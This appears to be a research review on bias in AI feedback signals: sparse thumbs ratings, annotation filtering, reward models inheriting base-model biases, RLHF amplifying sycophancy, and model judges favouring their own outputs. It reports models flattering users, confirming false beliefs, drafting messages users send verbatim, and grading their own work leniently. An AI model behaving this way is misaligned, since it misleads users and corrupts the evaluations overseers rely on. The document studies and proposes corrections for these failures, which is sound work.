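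Other patient surveys show why this is hard to check. *Evaluation of non-response to the In-Center Hemodialysis Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers* found significant differences between dialysis patients who answered and those who did not. *Do Differential Response Rates to Patient Surveys Between Organizations* examined a survey of English cancer patients in which hospitals' response rates ranged from 38.9% to 77.4%. Chance explained 32% of the variation and differences in patients another 58%, leaving little that the hospitals' own actions could explain. Hospitals with higher response rates also had better scores on every question. Nonresponse may have biased the scores, but the pattern could also arise because patients who seldom answer, such as younger people and those in deprived areas, report worse care when they do.

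Thumbs ratings allow a fair comparison of two models only if equally satisfied users are equally likely to rate either one. Randomly assigning users gives the models similar audiences, but a model can still affect which users click. For example, the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew might have made pleased users more likely to click without pleasing more users.

### Reweighting sparse thumbs ratings

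Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 Google developers who used an AI coding assistant over nine weeks in 2025. The developers used the thumbs buttons to rate only about 200 of about 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 120 of about 6,300 conversations (2%). At least two-thirds of the developers therefore never clicked a button, even though the study included only people who had used the assistant more than ten times.

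If users rate conversations on some topics more often than others, a developer can correct for the difference because it can see the topic of every conversation, rated or not. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, use a language model's numerical representations of prompts to sort conversations into topics. They estimate the share of satisfied users in each topic from the ratings, then average these estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations rather than its share of ratings. If a topic has few ratings, the method moves its estimate towards the overall average.

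Suppose half of all conversations are about coding and satisfy 90% of users, while the other half are about writing and satisfy 70%. If 1% of coding users and 3% of writing users leave a rating, regardless of whether they are satisfied, 75% of the ratings will be positive. Weighting the two topics equally gives the true figure of 80%.

This works only if selection is ignorable within a topic, meaning that satisfied and dissatisfied users in the same topic are equally likely to click:

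P(R | Y, c) = P(R | c),

where *R* is whether the user gives a rating, *Y* is whether they were satisfied and *c* is the topic. The assumption fails if, among people who ask for help with a password, the frustrated ones click more often. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, dissatisfied users click three times as often as satisfied ones. If this is true in every topic and the topics are otherwise alike, reweighting leaves the estimate at 57%.

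Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method by simulating clicks on responses from UltraFeedback. They counted a response as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10, which made the true share 62.5%. The table shows each estimate's error, in percentage points, as they increased the extra clicks from dissatisfied users.

| Estimate | No extra clicks | Up to 3 times as many | Up to 10 times | Up to 30 times |
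|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw thumbs ratings | 2.5 | 18.0 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| Reweighted by topic | 0.8 | 13.0 | 26.1 | 32.8 |
| Reweighted, with assumptions about click rates | 12.5 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 12.9 |

Reweighting by topic was nearly exact when satisfaction did not affect clicking, but otherwise it removed less than a third of the error. For each topic, a developer observes two numbers, the positive and negative ratings, but needs three: the share of satisfied users and the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Many combinations of these three fit the data equally well.

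The estimates in the last row add a rough assumption that about 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. This reduced the error considerably, but the test was favourable because the simulation drew satisfied users' click rates evenly from 2% to 12%, making the average exactly the assumed 7%. When dissatisfied users did not click more often, the assumption made the estimate worse. Even in the setting with up to ten times as many clicks, the method's 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%.

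In practice, a developer does not know these click rates. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating them from the feedback counts by assuming that half of all conversations are satisfactory. In the example of 10,000 conversations, 0.8% received a thumbs-up and 0.6% a thumbs-down. Under that assumption, the estimated click rate for satisfied users is twice 0.8%, or 1.6%, and dissatisfied users appear to click 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, times as often. In fact, satisfied users click 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users click 3 times as often. Calculating satisfaction from the estimates gives 0.8/1.6, or 50%, which is the same 50% assumed at the start.

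They reply that the method allows a wide margin around the assumed rates, enough to cover any product that satisfies between 30% and 70% of its users. But they also cite a deployment outside that range, where an estimated 83% of users were satisfied, compared with 34% in the raw feedback.

Collecting ratings for a random sample of conversations avoids most of these assumptions. If 80% of conversations are satisfactory, a random sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within four percentage points of the true figure. But finding someone to rate them is difficult. Users can decline, which brings back nonresponse. An outside rater can judge whether a response is correct but may not know whether it satisfied the user.

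### Higher ratings for disempowering conversations

Self-selection also makes it hard to tell what users like. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that had "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could distort a user's beliefs or that the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted. In others, it wrote messages to romantic partners that users appeared to send word for word.

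The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 classify more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall baseline. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment potential and consistent across topics.

Users also gave above-average ratings when the conversation showed that they had adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below the baseline when there were signs that users had acted or made judgments against their own values, often because those users expressed regret. Users apparently gave lower ratings when they noticed the harm, and people seldom notice that a belief they hold is false.

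The ratings do not show that users preferred the disempowering response to a better one. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have rated it highly because of another part, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different response.

Differences in how often users click could also produce the gap. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with every kind of conversation, but those who confide in the model are more inclined to thank it, so 2% of the satisfied users click after personal conversations and 1% after others. If 3% of dissatisfied users click after either kind, 73% of the ratings for personal conversations will be positive, compared with 57% for the rest. The consistent pattern across topics is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, though people may also differ in gratitude within a topic.

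Training a model on these ratings will reward the disempowering conversations, whatever the cause of the gap. How much this affects the model depends on the other training data. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, using 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering responses. Using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses did not much change how often the chosen response was disempowering.

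Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations during the year, but the raters may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people have a reason to click thumbs-down. Personal conversations would then make up a larger share of the feedback even if they had not become more common overall.

### Reading feedback from the next message

AI developers can look for signs of satisfaction in what users write next instead of waiting for them to click a rating. In the study of Google developers, Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of every message after the first in a conversation. It labelled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive, over 13 times as many as had thumbs ratings. Its labels matched those of human readers in 85% of negative cases and 69% of positive ones.

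This method also has nonresponse, because a user who leaves sends no next message. A third of the conversations ended after one request, and those users may have found the answer or given up. Negative conversations averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones, so counting feedback by turn gives more weight to people who are having trouble.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found feedback far more often in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models. In a sample of 34 conversations, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback. Part of the difference comes from how the studies defined it. Liu and colleagues counted any sign that a response had fallen short, including a rephrased request, whereas Nam and colleagues looked for emotion. A polite request to label the axis of a chart would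 be negative feedback under Liu's definition but neutral under Nam's.

Automated detection can easily miss such feedback. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find it in full conversations, the model detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Positive feedback was rare and came after prompts that were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for fulfilling inappropriate requests, and some used praise to coax it into harmful tasks. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise could therefore reward misuse. Liu and colleagues instead used complaints to guide rewrites of the model's responses, then trained models on the rewrites. This helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests.

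Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful and that automatic evaluation hides its value. They took users' complaints from real conversations and excluded those that reflected only personal taste, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe, which left about half. They then had two models revise the responses with and without the user's complaint. The larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% without the complaint to 53% with it.

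They then asked a model judge to compare the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the complaint had resolved the issue. The judge chose that revision only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It could also declare a tie, so it did not necessarily prefer the other revision in the rest.

An earlier result from Liu and colleagues fits this argument. They used a reward model to compare responses written using the user's complaint with responses written from scratch. The responses that used the complaint won 48% of comparisons when the reward model was given the complaint, but only 19% when it was not.

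The figures from real conversations are uncertain, however. A language model decided whether each revision had resolved the issue, and its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. It also judged success by whether the revision addressed the complaint, which favours revisions written with the complaint in view. Don-Yehiya and colleagues have firmer evidence from responses in which they planted errors, where agreement was 0.81. On these responses, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose it 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

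### Labels that go missing in annotation

Paid annotators also leave some tasks unlabeled. In HelpSteer2, under 10% of samples had fewer than three usable labels, because annotators had skipped the task or marked both responses as invalid. Skipping usefully removes some guesses, but if annotators skip the subjects they know least about, the labels will mostly describe easier prompts, and a reward model will learn little about the hard ones. The developer can check whether skipped tasks differ from the rest because it has their full text, whereas a hospital knows little about patients who don't answer its survey.

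Developers create more gaps by discarding labels. Wang and colleagues removed about 30% of their tasks before training, first 10% for wide disagreement and then 22% of the rest as near-ties. Such filtering makes annotators look more reliable and can make their preferences look stronger.

Suppose 60% of annotators would mark one response "slightly better" and 40% would mark the other "slightly better". If three annotators label each such pair, all three pick the more popular response 21.6% of the time and all three pick the other 6.4% of the time. In the other 72% of pairs, they split two to one, the average rounds to zero, and the pair is dropped. The more popular response therefore wins 77% of the pairs that are kept, although only 60% of annotators prefer it.

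Under the Bradley–Terry model, these results fit a score difference of 1.22, three times the 0.41 that fits the annotators' actual preferences. If the popular response won only because it was longer, the filter would triple the length bias before training began. The factor depends on the number of annotators and the strength of their verdicts, but removing split votes always exaggerates a preference in a case like this.

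Filtering also causes a problem on contested questions. A survey researcher who finds the public divided 60 to 40 reports that division as a result, but a developer who discards split votes loses most of the examples from which a reward model could learn that people disagree.

Model judges leave gaps in the data when they refuse to answer or give a verdict in a form the evaluator cannot read, as some of the small judges in PRIMEAPE often did. The evaluator can ask again, but a judge that refuses to compare responses on a sensitive subject may refuse every time. Leaving out these pairs assumes that each model would have won them at the same rate as the rest. If a new model wins 55% of the valid verdicts and 10% of verdicts are invalid, its true win rate could be anywhere from 49.5% to 59.5%, so it might not be better than its rival.

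## How models take over human biases and training enlarges them

A language model can pick up human biases during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of mostly human writing. It can also pick them up later, if developers train it against a reward model built from preference labels. This later training can strengthen any bias in the reward model, so a slight preference among raters may become a consistent pattern in the finished model's responses.

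### Survey questions put to language models

If models absorb response biases from human text, they should react to a badly worded survey question much as people do. *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine models. The researchers took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a US survey, and altered them in five ways that shift people's answers. The five changes were rewording a neutral choice as "Wouldn't you agree that...?", replacing "not allow" with "forbid", reversing the options, adding "don't know", and adding or removing a middle option. As a control, the researchers introduced typos and scrambled letters, which hardly affect people's answers. Each model answered every version 50 times.

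The table shows results for three of the models. Llama 2 70B chat is a version of Llama 2 70B trained with RLHF. In the first three rows, a positive number is a change in the direction expected from people. The changes appear to be in percentage points, and those in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Alteration | Expected from people | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
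| "Wouldn't you agree...?" | More agreement | +7.3 | +11.1 | +5.5 |
| "Forbid" for "not allow" | Less willingness to forbid | −42.2 | (+4.0) | +25.3 |
| "Don't know" added | Fewer middle answers | +2.4 | +1.6 | −11.9 |
| Typos in the questions used for the first row | No change | (−3.3 to −2.4) | (−5.3 to +4.0) | −28.7 to −11.7 |

Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that models generally fail to reproduce human response biases. None of the nine models matched people on all five alterations, and all nine reacted to at least some typos. However, six of the nine did show acquiescence, agreeing significantly more often when the question invited agreement. Typos in the same questions had no significant effect on three of these six, all built on Llama 2 70B, so general instability does not explain their shift. It could explain the shift in GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers moved two to five times as far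 in response to typos as in response to the invitation to agree.

Some of the other results are hard to interpret. Even if a model picks at random, adding a sixth option to a list of five should reduce the share of answers in the middle by 3.3 percentage points, about the size of the change in the Llama models. For option order, the researchers treat a positive score as human-like, but their published formula gives zero or a negative score to a respondent who always picks the first option.

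RLHF did not make the models more human-like. The chat versions of Llama 2 tended to react less than the plain versions to changes in wording, although the table shows an exception for acquiescence. But they reacted more to typos, by an average of 68% where typos significantly affected both versions of a model. The study did not ask people the altered questions, so it can compare only the direction of the changes in the models' answers with earlier survey research, not their size.

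Later studies disagree about how closely models resemble people. Braun's models tended to reject the option that a question singled out. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites newer work by Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier that reports human-like biases in models' survey answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". If models simply absorbed a habit of agreeing from human text, they should all lean the same way. According to the same paper, developers can often remove such a leaning by measuring how a model answers an input with no content and adjusting its other answers accordingly.

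### Leanings that come from the base model

Pretraining can shape a model's biases even when the result does not resemble human behaviour. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effect of pretraining from that of later training by finetuning two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions and answers. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, then measured 32 biases from psychology, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.

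The trained models resembled others with the same base model more than others with the same instruction data. On a clustering score that runs from −1 to 1, grouping them by base model scored 0.10, grouping them by instruction data 0.03, and grouping them at random 0.01. Even the highest score is low, so the base model left much of the variation unexplained. The base models, OLMo and T5, differ in design and size as well as pretraining text, so the text may not be the whole cause. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

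Reward models also keep traces of the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of reward models on identical preference data, one built on Google's Gemma 2 and the other on Meta's Llama 3.2. They then asked what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and had each reward model score its entire vocabulary as possible answers. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love".

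This gap narrowed over the first third of training on the Skywork preference data, then stayed about the same. On another dataset, closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and reward models built on a third model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that reward models tend to rank their own base model's responses higher than other reward models do, whatever their training data. A reward model's bias may therefore come from its base model rather than from the preference labels.

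### Padding, jargon and flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared four reward models with people, using their rewritten pairs, which differ mainly in one feature. The last column of the table is calculated from a sample of 2,500 pairs in Skywork, the models' training data. It shows how often the label favoured the response with the feature when only one response had it or, for length, how often the label favoured the longer response.

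| Exaggerated feature | Preferred by people | Preferred by reward models | Favoured by training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 46% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 54% |
| Lists and similar structure | About the same as reward models | 89.5% | 66% |
| Vagueness | Far less often than reward models | About 61% | 4% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less often than people | 47% |

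People preferred the padded response in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but part of it could come from ties, which people could declare and reward models almost never produce. A tie counted as not preferring the padded response.

The difference in length between two responses correlated at 0.67 with the reward models' choices and at −0.09 with people's. Together with the win rate of only 60%, the models' high correlation suggests that they favoured heavy padding much more consistently than light padding.

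The reward models chose the sycophantic response about as often as humans did overall, but Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. If the models had chosen at random, they would have disagreed with the majority on about 50%.

The study also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. They preferred the sycophantic response in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The prompts expressed opinions, for instance that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The human raters were judging replies to someone else's opinion and may not have shared it. Users rating replies to their own opinions might have preferred the sycophantic response more often, closer to the rate for the models.

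### Who labelled the training data

Most of the preference labels in Skywork came from models, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Skywork-Reward*. Bharadwaj and colleagues nevertheless describe the preferred responses as chosen by humans and trace the reward models' biases to flaws in the human data.

| Source of the preference | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
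| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| Human helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% |
| A rule applied to human safety labels | 6,709 | 8% |

In the last group, people had labelled prompts as harmful or harmless and responses as refusals or not. Liu, Zeng and colleagues then treated refusals as better for harmful prompts and answers as better for harmless ones. Only about 9% of the preferences therefore come from people's ratings of how good a response was. The shares are approximate for the experiment because its reward models were trained on a slightly smaller, later version of Skywork.

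The reward models may also have learned from other labels. Two of the four belong to the GRM family. Christian and colleagues note that GRM's developers first trained these models on a mixture of 632,000 pairs from other datasets, so any preference the two models show could come from that mixture.

The reward models' preference for jargon is close to that in their training labels and well above people's. They may well have inherited it, but mostly from ArmoRM's choices. ArmoRM may in turn have learned it from people, though the people in this experiment mostly rejected jargon.

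The preference for length is harder to explain, because on average the labels slightly favoured the shorter response. They may still have favoured longer responses to everyday questions, since half of the pairs labelled by ArmoRM are mathematics problems and the GPT-4 pairs come from a dataset built to counter such biases. The models' preference could also have come from their base models or, in the GRM models, from the earlier mixture.

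On vagueness, the models' preferences are the opposite of those in the labels, but the models may have chosen some vague responses for their layout. They strongly favoured lists, and in the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague response is a list of headed points while the specific one is continuous prose. The researchers also labelled these pairs themselves, because the questions required specialist knowledge.

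The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues shows that reward models can differ sharply from people. They conclude that standard training magnifies small flaws in the data, but none of the five features they tested is a clear case of a reward model enlarging a human bias. People disliked padding and jargon, liked lists about as much as the models did, and chose flattery slightly more often.

### How optimization raises a trait

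There is firmer evidence that training can enlarge a bias at the next stage, when developers train a language model to score well on the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They start from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the original model.

The distance, known as the KL divergence, measures how much the probabilities of different responses have changed. Developers include it so that training for reward does not erase everything the model has learned. A larger β weakens this restraint and puts more weight on reward.

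This goal has an exact solution. The ideal trained model gives response *y* the probability

new probability = old probability × e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for *y*, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's responses. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights the responses that the model could already give, and those with higher rewards gain probability at the expense of the rest.

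Now let *g* be 1 if a response has some trait, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, and 0 otherwise. The average of *g* is the share of responses with the trait, and training changes it by

new share − old share = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

A trait becomes more common if responses with it tend to have a higher exponentiated reward, e^(βr), and less common if they tend to have a lower one. Nonresponse bias follows the same formula, with the probability of answering in place of the exponentiated reward.

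Suppose 30% of the original model's responses have a trait, and raters prefer a response with the trait to one without it 55% of the time. Suppose also that a response's reward depends only on whether it has the trait. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two rewards differ by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. If responses without the trait have a reward of 0, their exponentiated reward is 1 for any β.

At β = 1, responses with the trait have an exponentiated reward of e^0.20, or about 1.22. Then Z = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.22 = 1.07, and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.22 − 1), or about 0.047. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.044, so the trait's share rises from 30% to about 34%. At β = 10, the exponentiated reward for the trait is about 7.4, and the share rises to 76%.

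The raters' preference is 55% throughout. The share rises so far because the optimization acts on any difference in reward, however small, and a larger β strengthens this effect. In HH-RLHF and Arena, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time when the two differed in agreeableness. With that figure, the same calculation gives 38% at β = 1 and 94% at β = 10. These results are only illustrative, because real rewards vary within each group and real training only approximates the ideal solution.

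The effect also depends on how common the trait is at the start. If the original model never agrees with a particular mistake, training has no such responses to reweight, and their share stays at zero. For the same reason, Shapira and colleagues point out, a model that is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes can't become much more sycophantic on that question.

### Rare responses and misleading averages

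Shapira and colleagues also show that, under the Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data, agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when raters' average log-odds of preferring the agreeing response are positive. Agreeing responses can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward, if they win by small margins and lose the rest by large ones.

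Suppose 90% of agreeing responses are subtle and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are blatant and lose to it 99% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the subtle ones and −4.60 for the blatant ones, so the weighted average is −0.09. A developer comparing average rewards would conclude that the reward model slightly favours corrections.

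Training can still increase agreement. If 30% of responses agree at the start, the covariance formula gives about 37% at β = 1. Blatantly agreeing responses almost disappear, but subtly agreeing ones increase by a larger amount. Agreement falls only when β is below about 0.1, where the change depends mainly on average rewards. At higher values, the best-scoring responses matter more. A developer could therefore see crude flattery disappear while the model agrees with more mistakes overall.

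Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and several public reward models scored them. The responses that accepted the mistake had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the questions.

They then had a different model answer each question several times and kept the response with the highest reward. As the number of attempts grew, agreement increased on the questions where the reward model had favoured it and decreased on the others. This matches the theory's prediction, even though the researchers had measured the reward difference on another model's responses.

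The reward models favoured correction on most of the questions, so these results do not imply that optimization always makes a model more sycophantic overall. The model agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before it, but that comparison cannot isolate the cause. The experiments support the link from reward to behaviour, but they started from finished reward models, so they do not test whether the reward differences came from raters who like agreement.

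### Training pairs that penalise a feature

Length controls like those used by AlpacaEval and Arena adjust evaluation results, but to change what a model learns, a developer has to correct the reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial training pairs that contradict the bias. They found training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They trained the reward model further on these new pairs, in which the response with the feature is always the rejected one. They used 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature, and for lists and jargon they added some ordinary examples from Arena.

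The method reduced the reward models' average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% across the five features. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 percentage points) and jargon (17.1 points), and by 3.4 points for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had already chosen lists about as often as people did and sycophantic responses slightly less often, so pushing them further away from these features overcorrected.

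Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the reward models on the new length, jargon and vagueness pairs together. The models then chose the padded response 45.2% of the time instead of 60.1%, which is closer to people's 33.7%. Their average score on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%. But their disagreement with people on the length pairs fell by just 3.6 points, so they were not much better at predicting when people would prefer the longer response.

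The way the researchers built the pairs may explain this. The longer version of a losing response always loses, so the reward model learns that extra length is bad, but the new pairs include no examples in which it is useful. A developer could add such examples, but would need human judgments to identify them. Measuring people's preference for a feature before correcting it would also help, because the method made matters worse where the models had little or no excess preference to remove. The study did not train a language model against the corrected reward models, so it does not show whether the language model's responses would improve.

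### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for the optimization stage that leaves the labels and the reward model as they are. It replaces the reward with

corrected reward = r − λA,

where A is 1 if the response endorses a false belief of the user's and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ is the average exponentiated reward of the agreeing responses and m₀ that of the others. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training will not increase agreement, and the penalty is zero.

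In the example of a trait that raters prefer 55% of the time, m₁/m₀ is e^(0.20β), so λ is 0.20 whatever the value of β. Subtracting λ removes the trait's advantage, and its share stays at 30%. The order of rewards stays the same among agreeing responses and among the others, so the model can still learn everything else from the reward model. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to keep agreement from rising, this correction leaves the model closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. The correction does not reduce the sycophancy that the model had before training.

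Shapira and colleagues did not test this penalty in training. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy when they selected the best-scoring of several responses. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether their smaller adjustment would preserve more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder penalty.

A developer using the penalty would need to know which prompts contain a false belief, because penalising all agreement would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. The developer would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a response endorses a belief only by omission.

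Detection errors do more harm as optimization gets stronger. Suppose a detector consistently misses one fifth of the agreeing responses in the 55% example, and the developer keeps the penalty at 0.20. At β = 1, agreement rises only from 30% to 31%. At β = 10, it rises to about 50%, because the missed responses keep their full advantage and grow from 6% of all responses to 32%. This is still better than the 76% without a penalty, but the detector now misses most of the remaining agreeing responses.

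## Biases that model judges add

Survey respondents almost never grade their own answers, but model judges often do, because developers use the same few models to write responses and to compare them. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses more than their quality justifies. Researchers also use the term more loosely when a judge favours responses from related models, such as others by the same company.

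### Allowing for quality

A judge that rates its own responses highest may simply write the best ones. Suppose judge A gives its own responses an average of 8 and judge B's responses 7, while B gives A's responses 7 and its own 6. A rates its own work a point above B's, but so does B, so A is probably the better writer. A is also the more lenient judge by one point. To allow for both, researchers fit a formula to the scores:

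score = overall average + writer's quality + judge's leniency + γ (if the judge is also the writer).

The own-work premium, γ, is the average score for own work minus the average for the other's work. In this example it is (8 + 6)/2 − (7 + 7)/2, which equals zero.

The formula counts anything that all the judges favor as quality. If every model rates the same polished style highly, the premium will be zero even if people dislike that style. Detecting a shared bias requires human judgments of the same texts.

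### Which study answers which question

Findings on self-preference seem to conflict, largely because researchers measure judges against different standards. Wedgwood and colleagues and Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges' choices with people's choices for the same pairs. Three other studies mainly compared models with one another: *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026).

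| Study | Standard of comparison | What it can detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedgwood and colleagues | People | Any extra liking for OpenAI's responses, including a taste that all models share | +12 percentage points for GPT-5.1 |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | People and six unrelated judges | Extra liking for a related model's responses | +5 to +11 points in nine of twelve combinations |
| Żatuchin | Other models | Extra liking for the judge's own prose over a person's | +1.9 points, not significant |
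| Chae and colleagues, without labels | Other judges | Extra liking for the judge's own choices, with no prose involved | About zero on average |
| Popov, without labels | Other judges | Extra liking for prose from the judge's own family of models | +0.34, −0.28 and +0.55 on a ten-point scale |

In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues calculated how much more often a judge preferred a related model's responses than people did, then subtracted the same excess for unrelated judges. Only two of the twelve combinations pair a judge with the same model, so the study is mostly evidence about related models. In those two, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points, and Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own by 3.2.

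Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. Across 21,828 choices, the own-work premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment would often have missed a premium below 3.4 points. PRIMEAPE's two same-model results average 3.4 points, so the two studies do not clearly disagree. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the question is relevant to its business.

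The preference that the models shared was much stronger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. A developer who used any of these models to compare human and AI writing would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion from people.

Chae and colleagues tested for self-preference without asking the models to write prose. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers adjusted for quality and leniency, the advantage was 0.18 points, and it fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores. Such a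 judge overrates weak selections, including its own, and the adjustment can count this as self-preference.

An analysis that kept all ten judges and let the premium differ between them also found no significant average premium. But the premiums varied widely, with a standard deviation of roughly half a point, so some judges may favour their own selections while others mark them down. The experiment can't detect whether judges prefer their own writing style, because every model chose from the same sentences. Style may matter a good deal, since Żatuchin cites a study in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

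Popov had newer models from three companies each write one text for each of 30 briefs, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored all 90 texts. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon favoured their own family's texts, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked its family's down. With only three judges, each result also depends on the preferences of the other two. Still, self-preference seems to differ between judges even in direction, so an average near zero doesn't show that any particular judge is unbiased.

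### Names on the same text

Chae and colleagues found a much more consistent effect when they told judges who had made a selection. They paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally, then described each one as "your own selection" in some runs and "another language model's" in others. Half of these labels were false. Calling a selection the judge's own raised its score by an average of 0.43 points compared with calling it another model's. The true source made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten judges rated selections higher under the "own" label, and most both raised scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered scores for those labeled as another model's.

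The effect also appeared with full-length research proposals, though not for every quality. The "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1. A simple halo effect would have raised all the scores, so the pattern looks more like a stereotype of the judge's own ideas as exciting but impractical.

Popov's other experiment used four texts Popov had written without AI, including an exam answer and part of a book. The same three judges scored each text 152 times under each of six filenames. One filename was neutral, two contained a person's name, and three named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The judges did not consistently favour filenames that named their own company's AI. Averaged over the four texts, naming it instead of a rival changed scores by between −0.10 and +0.05 points.

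Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed large effects in opposite directions that were hidden by the average. It scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under a rival's, but scored the book excerpt 0.56 points lower. The effect also depended on how the judge received the text. Popov had put the filenames in the prompt. In a small follow-up on the exam answer, Claude's name raised the score when the text was in the prompt but lowered it when the judge opened a file.

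Some of this variation could be specific to the four texts, so Popov repeated the test on the 90 model-written ones. A little over 60% of the variation caused by filenames was consistent from text to text for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. An evaluator could correct for the consistent part by subtracting each filename's average effect, but this would leave most of the variation for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Removing filenames before judging is simpler and deals with both the consistent and inconsistent variation.

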